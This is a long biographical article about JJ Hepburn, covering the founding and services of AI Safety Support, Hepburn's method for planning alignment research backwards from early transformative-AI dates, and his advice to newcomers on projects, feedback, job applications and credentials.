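# JJ Hepburn: co-founder of AI Safety Support and chief executive of Ashgro

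## Hepburn's route into AI safety and the founding of AI Safety Support

JJ Hepburn is an Australian organiser who helps people and projects get started in AI safety. Hepburn is best known for co-founding AI Safety Support (AISS) with Linda Linsefors. From 2020 until it closed in July 2023, AISS offered advice, events and introductions to newcomers and early-career researchers. By late 2025 Hepburn was chief executive of Ashgro, a charity that handles accounting, grants and human resources for AI safety projects. Hepburn's writing is mostly short posts and comments on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

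The introductory guide *What is AI safety?* defines AI safety as preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm. People in Hepburn's circles are mainly concerned with human extinction or a catastrophe on a similar scale. Some people in the field do technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Others work on policy or forecast how AI will develop. Hepburn belongs to another group, which builds the services that all of these people rely on.

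Many of the people Hepburn set out to help came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA). Effective Altruism UQ, a student club at the University of Queensland, describes EA as using evidence and reasoning to work out which actions help other people most, and then taking those actions. Some who reason this way conclude that they should work on AI risk, and then have to find out how. People in the field call the steps from that first interest to a paid job the career pipeline. Unlike aspiring doctors, aspiring AI safety researchers in the late 2010s mostly could not look these steps up.

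### Before AI Safety Support

Hepburn's earliest known appearance in the field is a LessWrong comment from March 2018, posted under a funding appeal by RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence), a Dutch volunteer project to build an online course. The volunteers described the path to research-level understanding as "lonely, arduous, long, and uncertain". Learners had to pick up each concept from the paper that introduced it, usually with nobody to answer questions, and might still not become good enough to earn a living. RAISE asked for $30,000 to cover a year, and another $30,000 if donors were willing. In the comment, which is preserved on LessWrong's page *All of JJ Hepburn's Comments + Replies*, Hepburn wrote of being really excited and having a donation on the way.

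The founder of RAISE recounted in *RAISE post-mortem* that more than 80 people had volunteered to write material, but most had not kept turning up. The project then paid people instead, though in its first year it never had funding for more than two months ahead. It stopped in June 2019, after a research organisation declined to renew its support and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with EA, turned down an application. One insider told the founder that the field needed better research more than it needed more researchers. That objection applies to any attempt to bring more people into the field, including AISS. In November 2021, the founder drew a different lesson from a newer course that was going well. Its organisers taught from existing materials, whereas RAISE had tried to write its own.

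There is no reliable public account of Hepburn's education or of any job they held before 2020. Linsefors wrote in 2020 that both founders had a record of organising events such as AI Safety Camps. According to AI Safety Support's website, participants in these camps came from around the world, agreed on a research proposal, prepared online as a team and then spent nine days working on it together. AI Safety Support's *Past Events* list goes back to 2019 and includes two research workshops and an "unconference" (a meeting whose participants set the programme) in Blackpool, England. Some of these events predate the organisation, which listed them because they shared its motivation. The list doesn't name the organisers, so it doesn't show which events Hepburn helped to run.

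### The founding

AISS had a web page from May 2020 and held its first regular event on 7 June. In October it became an incorporated association in Australia, a legal form for small non-profit groups. Linsefors announced AISS on the EA Forum on 19 November. By then one founder had spent most of their working time on it since April and the other since June, but Linsefors did not make clear which was which.

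Linsefors did most of the public writing in this first year, including the announcement, the appeal for donations and the report on the survey. The earliest post by Hepburn listed in EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* dates from July 2021. Hepburn's share in the early decisions is therefore hard to determine, although both founders took career calls and hosted events.

In its announcement, AI Safety Support (2020) said its purpose was to fill gaps in the career pipeline. It promised "operational support" to early-career researchers and people moving from other fields, so that they could meet the community and test whether the work suited them. The founders did not propose to train anyone or direct anyone's research. They assumed that plenty of capable people were already trying to enter the field and were being held up by small obstacles: not knowing whom to ask, having nobody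 to discuss an idea with, or living far from the few cities where researchers gathered. RAISE had started from much the same diagnosis, but AISS chose conversations and a mailing list, which cost far less to produce than a course.

### The first services

The simplest service was a call with either founder, which anyone new to the field could book to discuss what to do next. The founders admitted that they did not have all the answers, but they offered a better overview of the available careers than most newcomers could put together themselves.

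The longest-running project was the AI Safety Discussion Day, an online meeting for people working on AI risk or planning to. It began as a monthly event and by October 2020 took place twice a month. The session on the second Monday ran from 18:00 to 21:30 UTC, which suited Europe, Africa and the Americas. The session on the fourth Monday, held every month except December, ran from 08:00 to 11:30 UTC, for Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa. This session was easier for Australians to attend because in November it began at 7 pm in Sydney, while the other began at 5 am on Tuesday.

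Each meeting at first combined a talk, an icebreaker and small-group discussions. The founders kept adjusting the format, and *Discussion Days*, the project's web page, describes a later version. A speaker could have the meeting's full attention for about an hour and a half, with 30 to 45 minutes suggested for the presentation and the rest for questions. For the group discussions, participants proposed topics, voted on them and joined groups of three to five by preference. Linsefors or Hepburn hosted and decided what to do next based on the time left and the mood of the conversation.

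Speakers were advised to make the talk useful to themselves, for instance by presenting something they wanted feedback on, and not to worry if part of the audience got lost. Linsefors reasoned that early ideas develop better in live conversation, and that blog posts and papers come later. Beginners could hear unfinished work from people well established in the field, including, in 2020, David Krueger on causality in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and Vanessa Kosoy on a scheme for learning people's preferences by asking them questions.

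It is difficult to judge how much this helped, because the organisers chose which participants' comments AI Safety Support published, and nearly all of them are favourable. Some describe concrete gains. For example, one doctoral student learned of research relevant to their project and later received further work that was not yet public.

The mentorship scheme was more of an experiment. Some people had told the founders that they wanted a mentor and others that they wanted to be one, and AISS offered to pair them. As a rule of thumb, a mentor had to be at least a third-year PhD student, or an independent researcher with a few publications. This is a low bar by academic standards, but Linsefors argued that the field was so new that such people were already senior to most others in it. Anyone could ask for a mentor, though the founders warned that experienced applicants would be harder to match,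 and people could sign up as both mentor and mentee. Each pair decided what their mentorship would involve. Sign-up for the first round closed on 30 November 2020, and the founders planned to make the pairs in December, with mentoring to start no earlier than January.

The shortage of mentorship that the scheme addressed persisted. A later survey of AI safety people in Australia and New Zealand, *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, included 20 people who hoped to work in the field and 17 who already did. Lack of mentorship scored 3.03 as a barrier, close to the 3.11 for lack of well-paid local jobs.

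The remaining services gathered things other people had made. AISS kept a shared calendar of every online AI safety event its founders knew of, whoever ran it, and a list of study guides, research agendas and similar material. When AISS closed, a user replying to its closure notice named its "lots of links" page, which seems to have grown out of that list, as a favourite overview of the field. Andrei Alexandru had created the AI Alignment Slack, a group-chat workspace, and the AISS founders set about enlarging it. Two of its channels served the Discussion Days, one for general follow-up and one for questions to the last speaker. Another was for people applying to graduate school, in the hope that students interested in AI safety would coordinate and end up in the same programmes. Others helped people introduce themselves or find a study partner.

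### How the founders paid themselves

All of this was free to its users, most of whom were students with little or no income. The founders could not do the work alongside other jobs, so they asked for donations.

AI Safety Support (AISS) published a funding appeal in 2020, while the Discussion Days were still monthly. Linsefors explained in it that the money would mainly pay the two founders' salaries. Two donors, one from Canada and one from the United States, had already pledged money, but only if they could deduct it from their taxes. AISS was therefore also looking for a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own. Other plans, including a survey of career bottlenecks, had to wait until the founders knew they could keep going for at least a year.

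By November they had part of what they needed. Donors in Canada and the United States could now make tax-deductible donations through another charity, Rethink Charity, as long as they told it that the money was for AISS. Smaller supporters could give regularly through Patreon or Ko-fi, two platforms that take a cut of each payment, or send money directly. But a fairly large donation the founders had expected was late, with no new date, and AI Safety Support told readers that donations would be especially useful at that time. Linsefors put no figure on the salaries in either text. The two founders had little financial margin, as they had committed most of their working time before securing a year's pay. Larger grants came later.

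### The career bottlenecks survey

The postponed survey went ahead in early 2021. It was meant to find out what was stopping people from working on AI safety, and Linsefors shared it as widely as possible. Linsefors estimated from the timing of the replies that about half the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The sample therefore leans towards interested outsiders and does not represent the field as a whole.

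In answer to one survey question, respondents said what they wanted help with and what would make them more efficient. In May 2021 Linsefors published replies to some of these requests in AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*. Many respondents wanted something that already existed. When one asked for a searchable database of AI safety papers, Linsefors linked to one. Another wanted an online course with quizzes and tests, and Linsefors sent them to the finished lessons of a project that had run out of money, a description that fits RAISE.

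Linsefors wrote that employers could not meet the wish for a detailed list of qualifications, because nobody knew exactly what a safety researcher needs to know, and that having your own ideas about what to research mattered most in getting a research job. One person wanted decent pay, job security and visible results. Linsefors replied that junior researchers do not usually get job security, and that people who would be unhappy with uncertain results should not do research. Linsefors told an economist who saw no way to contribute that their discipline probably had a lot to offer, but that they would have to find the research questions themselves.

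Linsefors left out every wish that had no useful reply, so the post makes the pipeline look easier to fix than it was. A reader asked whether a list of the unanswered wishes would follow.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, produced later and outside AISS, gives the fullest breakdown of the data, comparing respondents in industry with those in academia. It uses answers from 89 people in industry and 31 in academia on what would help them, and from 38 and 27 on what information they were missing. The academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas. People in industry asked more about jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability to employers. They also worried more about funding, perhaps because people on industry salaries have more to give up by leaving than doctoral students with stipends, though the analysis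 describes the difference as surprising. The groups are small and the line between industry and academia is often blurred, so these contrasts are only suggestive.

In a comment on that analysis, Linsefors added that a substantial fraction of respondents had asked for help that already existed without their knowing it. Linsefors could no longer remember the figure and guessed that it was between 20% and 70%. That range is too wide to rely on, but even its lower end would mean that one respondent in five needed only to be told where to look. This supports the founders' choice to offer calls, calendars and lists rather than new courses, though those services would not help respondents who lacked money or a job.

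Linsefors left AISS in bad circumstances a few months after the survey and never completed an analysis of it. Linsefors said no one working there was at fault. Hepburn stayed, and in late 2022 *What's Happening in Australia*, a directory of EA projects, listed Hepburn as co-founder and chief executive, working from Sydney with three colleagues in the United States and elsewhere. By then AISS's services included fiscal sponsorship for other projects, which it had sought for itself two years earlier.

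## Planning backwards from the date when transformative AI might arrive

In August 2021 Hepburn published a short post, *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, on LessWrong and the EA Forum. He mainly argues that someone whose median estimate for transformative AI (TAI) is 30 years away might have to plan to solve the alignment problem in five.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when TAI arrives. Forecasters usually lead with the median, the date by which TAI is as likely as not to have arrived. Hepburn thought this made the problem look "deceptively far away".

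Hepburn took the idea from the 2001 film *Spy Game*, in which a character accused of paranoia answers that Noah built the ark before the rain. Hepburn wrote that a man building an ark inland under a clear sky looks foolish. In light rain, people can reasonably argue that there will be no flood, and in heavy rain, that the worst must nearly be over. Waiting seems sensible until the water is rising, when there is no longer time to build even a raft. The story supports starting early, but Noah knew that the flood was coming. Hepburn had only probabilities, so he needed another way to decide how early to start.

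### From 2051 to 2026

The example assumes a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051. A plan that finishes around the median date has roughly an even chance of finishing too late, so Hepburn began by setting the deadline at 2036, citing the precautionary principle (guard against a grave harm before you are sure of it). Hepburn did not argue for 10% in particular and told readers to pick whichever early point made sense to them.

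The solution has to be in use by that deadline. Hepburn allowed five years to get from a "whiteboard solution", an initial idea that someone has only just sketched out, to a working system, so the sketch is due in 2031.

That left ten years for the research. Because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, Hepburn cut the ten years to five and set the target at 2026. Researchers who aim for 2026 and take twice as long as planned will still have their sketch in 2031 and a working system in 2036. Hepburn noted in the comments that, on these numbers, the work really ends at the 10% date.

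Of the 25 years between the median and the target, 15 come from choosing the 10% date, five from implementation and five from the planning fallacy. Most of the shift therefore depends on how much risk of being late the planner will accept, not on how research goes.

Hepburn also counted in months. The post puts 2036 about 170 months away. Subtracting five years leaves about 110 months, but Hepburn wrote "~104". The last figure, 52 months, is half of 104 and runs from August 2021 to December 2025, so Hepburn may have counted the months to the start of 2026 and doubled them. Half of 110 is 55 months, which ends in March 2026, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

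Some people would have to spend those months on study as well as research. A PhD could take up nearly all of them, which is relevant to Hepburn's view of PhDs.

### The method as a formula

Hepburn gave no formula, but the steps amount to this:

target = now + (deadline − implementation time − now) / 2

The target is halfway between today and the last date on which a whiteboard solution would still come in time. In the table, only one input changes at a time, and times are in whole years counted from 2021.

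| Assumption | Target |
|---|---|
| Hepburn's example | 2026 |
| Deadline at the median, 2051 | mid-2033 |
| Implementation takes two years | mid-2027 |
| Implementation takes ten years | mid-2023 |
| Research takes exactly as long as planned | 2031 |
| Research takes three times as long as planned | early 2024 |

Hepburn said that he used the numbers for ease of demonstration and that the model was probably not the best way to think about the problem. His caution matters because reasonable people could defend any row in the table, and the results differ by up to ten years. Even with the median as the deadline, the target is more than 17 years earlier, so the date to work towards is much earlier than the headline date with or without the 10% rule.

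Hepburn's method allows for overruns in the research but not in the implementation, although engineers, too, underestimate how long their work will take. The target date also moves if the planner recalculates it. Researchers who reach 2026 without results and keep the same deadline get a new target of mid-2028, then late 2029. They could continue almost until 2031 without ever feeling late, so the target has to be set once and not changed.

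More fundamentally, the formula gives the time available but not the time the problem needs. If alignment takes 20 years of research, setting a five-year target won't shorten it. The method is better suited to choosing between projects. A planner can ask which lines of research could realistically be finished in five years or less, and drop the others or start them knowing they may finish too late.

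### Replies to the post

Tao Lin, a LessWrong user, doubted that anyone could do the work so early. Even if a paper written in 2026 contained the solution that people would use in 2050, Lin wrote, its readers wouldn't be confident that it worked, because nobody knows how hard alignment is or how machine learning behaves at larger scales. Most plans would have to start with a theory and adapt it as the systems grew.

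Hepburn agreed that a solution from 2026 would probably not be relevant to a system built in 2050. But 2026 was the planned date for the solution, and 2050 was roughly the median date for TAI. Hepburn thought it optimistic to expect both that the research would finish on time and that TAI wouldn't arrive before the median date. Lin pressed the objection, arguing that alignment research is much harder while models are small, so its pace depends partly on when better models arrive. Lin would include a test on an AI as intelligent as a dog in a five-year plan, despite thinking that such an AI probably wouldn't exist by 2036.

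This is a serious problem for the formula, which treats research as an amount of work that people can move to an earlier date. Hepburn replied by defending the deadline and did not address that assumption. A better answer is that the plan is meant for the case in which TAI arrives early, when the weaker systems that come before it will probably arrive early too. A planner preparing for TAI in 2036 can expect something like Lin's dog-level AI some years before then. Researchers could then run the tests during the five years set aside for implementation, and the goal for 2026 would be a theory worth testing.

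Another comment passed on an argument for ignoring early timelines, such as anything before 2040. The argument was that anyone outside the top few researchers is far more likely to solve alignment after some years of building skills, so most people should aim to be useful later, as senior researchers. The commenter had doubts, because the argument fails if less experienced people can contribute to a five-year effort, or if they would learn nearly as much from working on one as from studying. The commenter thought both were somewhat true.

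A straight line between Hepburn's figures of 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2051 gives roughly a 21% chance of TAI before 2040. Someone who gives up on helping if TAI arrives that early would need to become a little over a quarter more effective in the remaining cases to make up for it. A few years of training could easily do that for a beginner. It would be a poor policy for everyone at once, though, because nobody would be prepared for TAI arriving before 2040. Hepburn didn't specify whether the plan was for one person or for the whole field.

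### The same method with forecasts from 2026

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in 2025 that a 2016 post had taken 8,500 words to justify a chance of just over 10% that TAI would arrive by 2036. Forecasts have since changed a lot. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay on how to plan when the date is deeply uncertain, gives its author's distribution for TAI, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. The lower end of that interval is the 10% point, so Hepburn's rule puts the deadline in 2029.

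If implementation takes five years, the whiteboard solution was due in 2024. The formula gives 2026 + (2029 − 5 − 2026) / 2, or 2025, which has already passed and is a year after the solution was due. Halving the remaining time creates a safety margin only if that time is positive. When it is negative, a planner can conclude from the formula only that no plan meets these conditions and that one of them has to change.

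One option is to accept more risk. A plan that takes five years to implement can't meet any deadline before 2031, and by the essay's estimate, the chance of TAI within five years is about one in five. Keeping the five years therefore already means accepting twice the risk in Hepburn's example. If the deadline is the median arrival date, the target becomes mid-2029.

The planner could also look for solutions that companies can put into practice faster. If researchers expect their work to take six months but it takes a year, companies have two years left to implement the results before 2029. That favours existing techniques over new theory. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly finds that detailed plans based on ready techniques are most valuable if TAI is close.

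Hepburn treated the arrival of TAI like Noah's flood, as something to prepare for, not delay. But governments and companies can affect the date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Since companies were not on track to align such systems, the forecasters called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, which would move the deadline in the formula.

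Their forecast relied heavily on a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. The report estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the report concerns the automation of AI research and has no evidence on whether an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else. People with longer timelines dispute this step, which may require data that is slow to collect.

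The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports less urgent forecasts. In a survey that closed in May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The published summary gives no date for a 10% chance, but with 2039 as the deadline, the formula gives a target of 2030. Hepburn's method still works as intended with these figures.

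Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected less. Superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical prediction, were the least accurate, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated progress. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that span decades, but the result supports Hepburn's advice not to plan around the median.

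### Planning for a range of dates

Hepburn reduced the distribution to one early date and planned for that. In *Broad Timelines*, Forethought recommends considering the whole distribution. The essay divides a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance of TAI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

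The two approaches can give opposite advice about the same project. One example in the essay is a book that would take about five years to have an effect. There is a one-in-five chance that TAI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have and may well be worth writing. Hepburn's rule would exclude the book because it misses the 2029 deadline. The essay's guess is that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

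Hepburn's rule makes more sense for work that has to be ready before TAI and is worth little afterwards, such as a method for aligning the first transformative systems. It rejects too many worthwhile plans for books, new organisations or careers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail without a fallback if the crucial events come later. Hepburn's method guards against only the first mistake.

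The right dates to plan for also depend on what a person has to offer. In its note on short timelines, Forethought estimates that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if TAI is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers, who can start at once, should lean towards the short end, and funders towards the long end, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. Forethought also rates outreach to students much lower if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035. This is a problem for career services like those AISS ran, because the newcomers they help need years to become useful. But Forethought presents the note as rough and admits that making the estimates on another day could have changed which timeline ranked first.

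Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that most of this effort was beside the point. Elmore said people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that a strong plan should survive changes in the forecast. Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and worse. In Elmore's view, they acted as if work counted only if it was finished by the median date, even though a project can do good every year it runs.

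One contributor accepted in a reply that people plan too much around a median year, but defended forecasting because it had brought the risk to governments' attention. Another thought that investing in skills, organisations or a movement could increase leverage about tenfold, enough to justify paths that might turn out to be too late.

Elmore's criticism applies to Hepburn's method only where unfinished work has value. A half-finished alignment solution may protect nobody, so it makes sense to plan that work around a deadline. But a careers call or discussion meeting helps the people who attend whether or not the service survives until 2036, and most of Hepburn's own work at the time was of that kind.

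## Advice to newcomers on getting started, feedback, applications and credentials

By late 2021 Hepburn was meeting about two new people in the AI safety community each week, most of them early-career researchers. According to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, notes that an interviewer called Chris published that December, Hepburn worked out who should talk to whom and introduced them, because fear of rejection made people put off introducing themselves. He then followed up to hold them to their plans. Three EA Forum posts published under his name between July 2021 and January 2022 gave advice to people he hadn't met.

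### Starting a project before feeling ready

"Getting started independently in AI Safety", from July 2021, is for people who have time and motivation but no mentor, laboratory or large computing budget. Hepburn agreed that a researcher needs some maths, probability and programming, but he thought many people kept studying long after they had enough, partly because they believed a project had to be useful or interesting to others.

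Hepburn argues that a newcomer gains more from six months on an alignment project, even one that fails, than from six months of further maths exercises. The exercises produce nothing that other researchers want to read. A failed project doesn't advance the field either, but the newcomer has practised planning and managing research, and their next project will probably go better.

Hepburn advised newcomers looking for a project to read papers "with the intention of getting distracted", following whatever interests them rather than working down a list. They needn't summarise the papers, since nobody will test them, but should write down what seems missing, unclear or wrong, and then look for answers. He saw a question with no good answer anywhere as an opportunity, and thought that even a post clarifying a small part of someone else's paper helps other people. Most questions will stay at one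 line, but a few will grow to a page, with ideas for experiments, and he recommended choosing the one they can't stop thinking about as their project.

Hepburn preferred to learn a technique when a project required it. He thought he understood some machine learning papers he had read until he tried to use their methods.

One commenter objected that plenty of people don't feel held back enough, and would do better to take a course in deep reinforcement learning before attempting a project in it. The commenter asked how readers can tell which group they are in. Another reader suggested starting anyway and taking the course after getting stuck. The commenter answered that beginners may not notice they are stuck. For example, some reinforcement learning code silently caps large rewards, so a beginner could spend weeks adjusting the rewards without any effect and never learn why. A good course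 covers such details in a sensible order.

Hepburn replied that advice is like medicine: some is safe for nearly everyone, and some should be taken only on prescription. If in doubt, he would start with the harder project and fall back on the course. That works when a project fails visibly, but when it fails in the way the commenter described, a beginner working alone may draw the wrong lesson from a fault that an experienced person might find in minutes. Hepburn's advice is therefore much safer for people who have somebody to ask.

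It also assumes that they can spare the time. Toon, who had worked on RAISE, told Chris that getting started might not be very hard for an average member of the rationalist community, but was unwilling to risk spending six months and getting nowhere. Toon thought people needed direction, encouragement and a way to pay the bills.

### Finding people to discuss the work with

*Enabling more feedback*, from December 2021, proposed a way for isolated researchers to find someone to ask for feedback. Hepburn published it, but Frances Lorenz wrote it on behalf of AISS. Researchers in an office get comments by chance, over lunch or from someone at the next desk. Independent researchers, and some academics, have to send out drafts or schedule calls. They must explain the background before they get a reaction, which leaves little room to explore an idea together.

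AISS wanted to host online sessions of about 90 minutes. A researcher would briefly present some work and then discuss it freely with the participants, who could leave at any time. A break after 45 minutes would let shy people leave without embarrassment. If the same people kept coming, they would get to know one another. AISS would also spare researchers the awkwardness of asking for help.

The three comments on the post contain no objections to the plan. One commenter recommends a moderator who picks the questioners and cuts people off when necessary, with separate rooms for different topics afterwards. The most serious difficulty, described in the post itself, is giving participants a reason to come, since they provide most of the value. They have to trust that the project is worth discussing and that the others won't spend the session asking for basic explanations. After the first event,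 one participant reported being "hungry for discussions", while another couldn't spare the time to attend regularly.

AISS therefore particularly sought participants who already knew the field. Beginners could offer to present a project if they had one, but those with only questions would get more from the Discussion Days or a career call.

### What a rejection is evidence of

"The Application is not the Applicant", from January 2022, was the most popular of the three posts, with 98 points on the EA Forum compared with 41 for each of the others. Two months later, *AI safety starter pack*, a guide for newcomers, recommended both it and the post on getting started.

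The post is about people who take a rejection as a judgement on themselves. When AISS was hiring in 2021, Hepburn offered to talk to everyone who hadn't reached the interview stage. He found that some would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. He told Chris that one had mentioned belonging to a group without saying that they had founded it. Another had assumed that Hepburn would look them up online.

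Hepburn had also met applicants who did worse in an interview than on paper, but he thought underselling was far more common than exaggeration. He gave no counts, and the people who accept such a call may not be typical. Still, he had both read the applications and spoken to the applicants, and few reviewers speak to the people they turn down.

He attributed the pattern to reviewers' incentives, since an organisation suffers if it hires a bad candidate but rarely notices that it has rejected a good one. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a career guide, makes the same point about coding interviews, which turn away many competent programmers. In statistical terms, reviewers aim for high precision (most people they accept are good) and tolerate low recall (they accept only a small share of good applicants).

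An invented example shows how little a rejection can mean. Suppose 400 people apply for 20 places, and 80 of them would do well. The reviewers choose 18 of those 80 and two people who wouldn't do well, so their precision is 90% and their recall is 22.5%. Of the 380 people they reject, 62 would have done well. An applicant who knew only these figures would estimate their chance of being suitable at 20% before the decision and about 16% after a rejection.

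The result is very different with 80 places. At the same precision, the reviewers accept 72 of the 80 suitable people, and only eight of the 320 they reject, or 2.5%, would have done well. Hepburn's reassurance therefore holds for programmes that have far more good applicants than places. SPAR, which matches applicants with research mentors, says its mentors often have more strong applicants than they can take.

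Hepburn advised applicants to assume that the reviewer is "incredibly lazy". Organisations usually get more applications before they add reviewers, so reviewers look for reasons to reject, especially early on. They know only what is on the page, and Hepburn had often rejected people whose answers gave him nothing to judge. He told applicants to study guides written for reviewers, and to reread a failed application to see what the reviewer had turned down. In his own rejection letters he tried to write "Your application was not…" rather than "You were not…".

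The same caution applies to news of other people's rejections. In *Uncommon career advice*, a later collection of notes, Hepburn described a funder rejecting a project because a better version might come along. Someone then plans the better version, hears of the rejection, concludes that funders don't want this kind of work and never applies.

Those notes also include advice to apply more often. Hepburn thought that someone who skips an application to study would often gain more from practising on a real one. Sydney AI Safety similarly asks people on its programme page not to rule themselves out because they aren't a perfect fit. This is good advice for one person, but if everyone follows it, reviewers have more applications to read and less time for each, which was the original problem. Hepburn also suggested that students draft an application years before they need it, even in their first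 year at university, to find out what they lack. This doesn't add to reviewers' work because the students don't have to send the draft to anybody.

A commenter observed that the January post treats the review process as fixed and leaves the applicant to adapt. The commenter thought this suited a short advice post, but the post does leave out what organisations could change.

Newcomers also rarely see how often people with jobs in the field have failed. In December 2021 Hepburn asked people working in AI safety about their unsuccessful applications, the boring parts of their work and their job security. His questions suggest he thought outsiders saw the published research and the job titles but little else.

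### Why reviewers rely on credentials

According to Chris's notes, Hepburn said that some people can't apply for research jobs, for instance because the form requires a PhD. A reader asked whom he had in mind. The reader could accept a PhD requirement for people working under a lead researcher on machine learning, but called it "totally insane" to use one to decide who should get food and housing while they try to solve the field's deepest problems. Hepburn replied that he wasn't sure exactly what he had meant and had probably used the PhD as an example.

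Hepburn's argument starts from the gap between what people can do and what they can show. Measuring ability directly takes a lot of time per person, so reviewers look for something quicker. A degree takes seconds to check and everyone knows roughly what it means, so it becomes the default signal of competence, even though Hepburn considered universities "incredibly inefficient" at producing competence or demonstrating it. He called credentials "often necessary but rarely sufficient".

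He also wrote that a PhD wasn't the only way into the field, and that university credentials were not, and should not be, the filter for people working on these problems. This is hard to reconcile with credentials often being necessary, which implies that somebody is using them as a filter. The most plausible reading is that he was describing how many reviewers behave and arguing that it shouldn't be the rule.

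Hepburn told Chris that some people were capable but "unassessably so". They can't write on an application that they read LessWrong a lot, so they take a first degree, then a master's in machine learning, then a PhD. Small differences grow along the way, because a person who comes 53rd in a competition for 50 places is almost as good as the one who comes 50th, but has a less prestigious name on the next application and may fall further behind. The route also takes longer than the five years in Hepburn's planning example from August 2021. One anonymous interviewee said that credibility matters little if artificial general intelligence is less than five years away.

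The reader who had asked about the PhD thanked Hepburn for making his views explicit, but argued that funders should be much more willing to turn down someone with a PhD and boring ideas, and to say that they want people working on the hard parts. Young people need to believe someone will pay them to work on the really hard problems, the reader said, and a funder that uses credentials at all gives them the impression that it won't pay for anything unusual.

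This would reward the right thing, but it would still take an expert to judge whether a strange idea is deep or merely confused, and the scarcity of experts is what led reviewers to credentials. TsviBT, an EA Forum user, has suggested asking applicants for "proof of novel work", meaning evidence that they have already done something about the problem that others haven't, such as a detailed and insightful piece of writing. A reviewer would still have to read it, but it would be better evidence than a promise. The "Clarifying X" posts that Hepburn recommended to beginners could serve this purpose.

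Funders could also accept more mistakes. Another anonymous interviewee told Chris that removing the worst 5% of alignment researchers would remove only about ten people, that the real problem was how few there were, and that anyone with the aptitude and the will to try should therefore get funding. Hepburn also discussed lowering the bar, but thought that weaker researchers might harm the community unless they worked from home or in a separate office. Separating them would reduce the harm from a wrong acceptance, but it would also cut them off from the casual feedback that AISS was trying to provide.

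### An invented applicant

Mara, who is invented, is a self-taught programmer without a degree who applies for a research fellowship.

| True of Mara | In the application | What feedback could do |
|---|---|---|
| Founded a reading group and runs it | "Member of a reading group" | Get Mara to state the role |
| Found an error while reimplementing a published experiment | A link to the code, with no explanation | Get Mara to add a paragraph on the error |
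| Has a detailed plan for a follow-up experiment | Two sentences, with the rest saved for an interview | Get Mara to put the plan on the page |
| Has never designed an experiment from scratch | Nothing | Point out the gap, which only a project can fill |
| Has no degree | No degree | Nothing, if the fellowship requires one |

In the top three rows, the applicant is better than the application and could fix most of the problems in an evening. But a reviewer who has read only the application doesn't know that Mara founded the group, so can't suggest mentioning it. At most, the reviewer can write that they saw little sign of initiative, which Mara may take as a judgment of character. Hepburn learned about omissions like this by talking to applicants, so the most useful feedback also takes the most time to give. Feedback also doesn't create more places, so if Mara's improved application ranks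 21st for 20 places, Mara will still be rejected.

### What organisations can afford to tell applicants

Ten minutes of written feedback for each of the 380 people rejected in the earlier example would take 63 hours. A stranger who receives feedback may also publish a badly worded sentence from it or threaten to sue. If each letter has a one in a thousand chance of leading to this, an organisation that sends 3,000 letters has a 95% chance of it happening at least once.

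A reviewer may have little feedback to give, even with unlimited time. *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*, a 2023 post that links to Hepburn's, distinguishes competitions for a few places from rounds that evaluate every application fully. After a full evaluation, feedback is "very little extra work". In a competition, reviewers skim the list for safe choices, and most applications fail because they don't stand out. A reviewer may also have a vague bad feeling about someone and never check whether it is justified, because similar candidates are available. Telling the applicant about it could do harm, since the next reviewer might not share the feeling. At SPAR, for example, each mentor shortlists applicants using different criteria, so a change that pleases one mentor may not help with another.

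Organisations can still give rejected applicants more than a bare refusal. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends at least two letters, one for people who only just missed a place and one for those who need much more training. Ideally, the near misses should get specific reasons. This means reading the applications more carefully, but only a few people need an individual reply. A programme can also send everyone the same short description of what its strongest candidates had in common. A comment on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* notes that some organisations have begun including links to courses in their rejections.

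Such links help only if they suit the reader. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by track and by how ready an applicant should be. Its top level includes MATS and the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped find the programmes, and their placements are rough, but a reviewer could use the grid to find Mara a more suitable programme in a few seconds.

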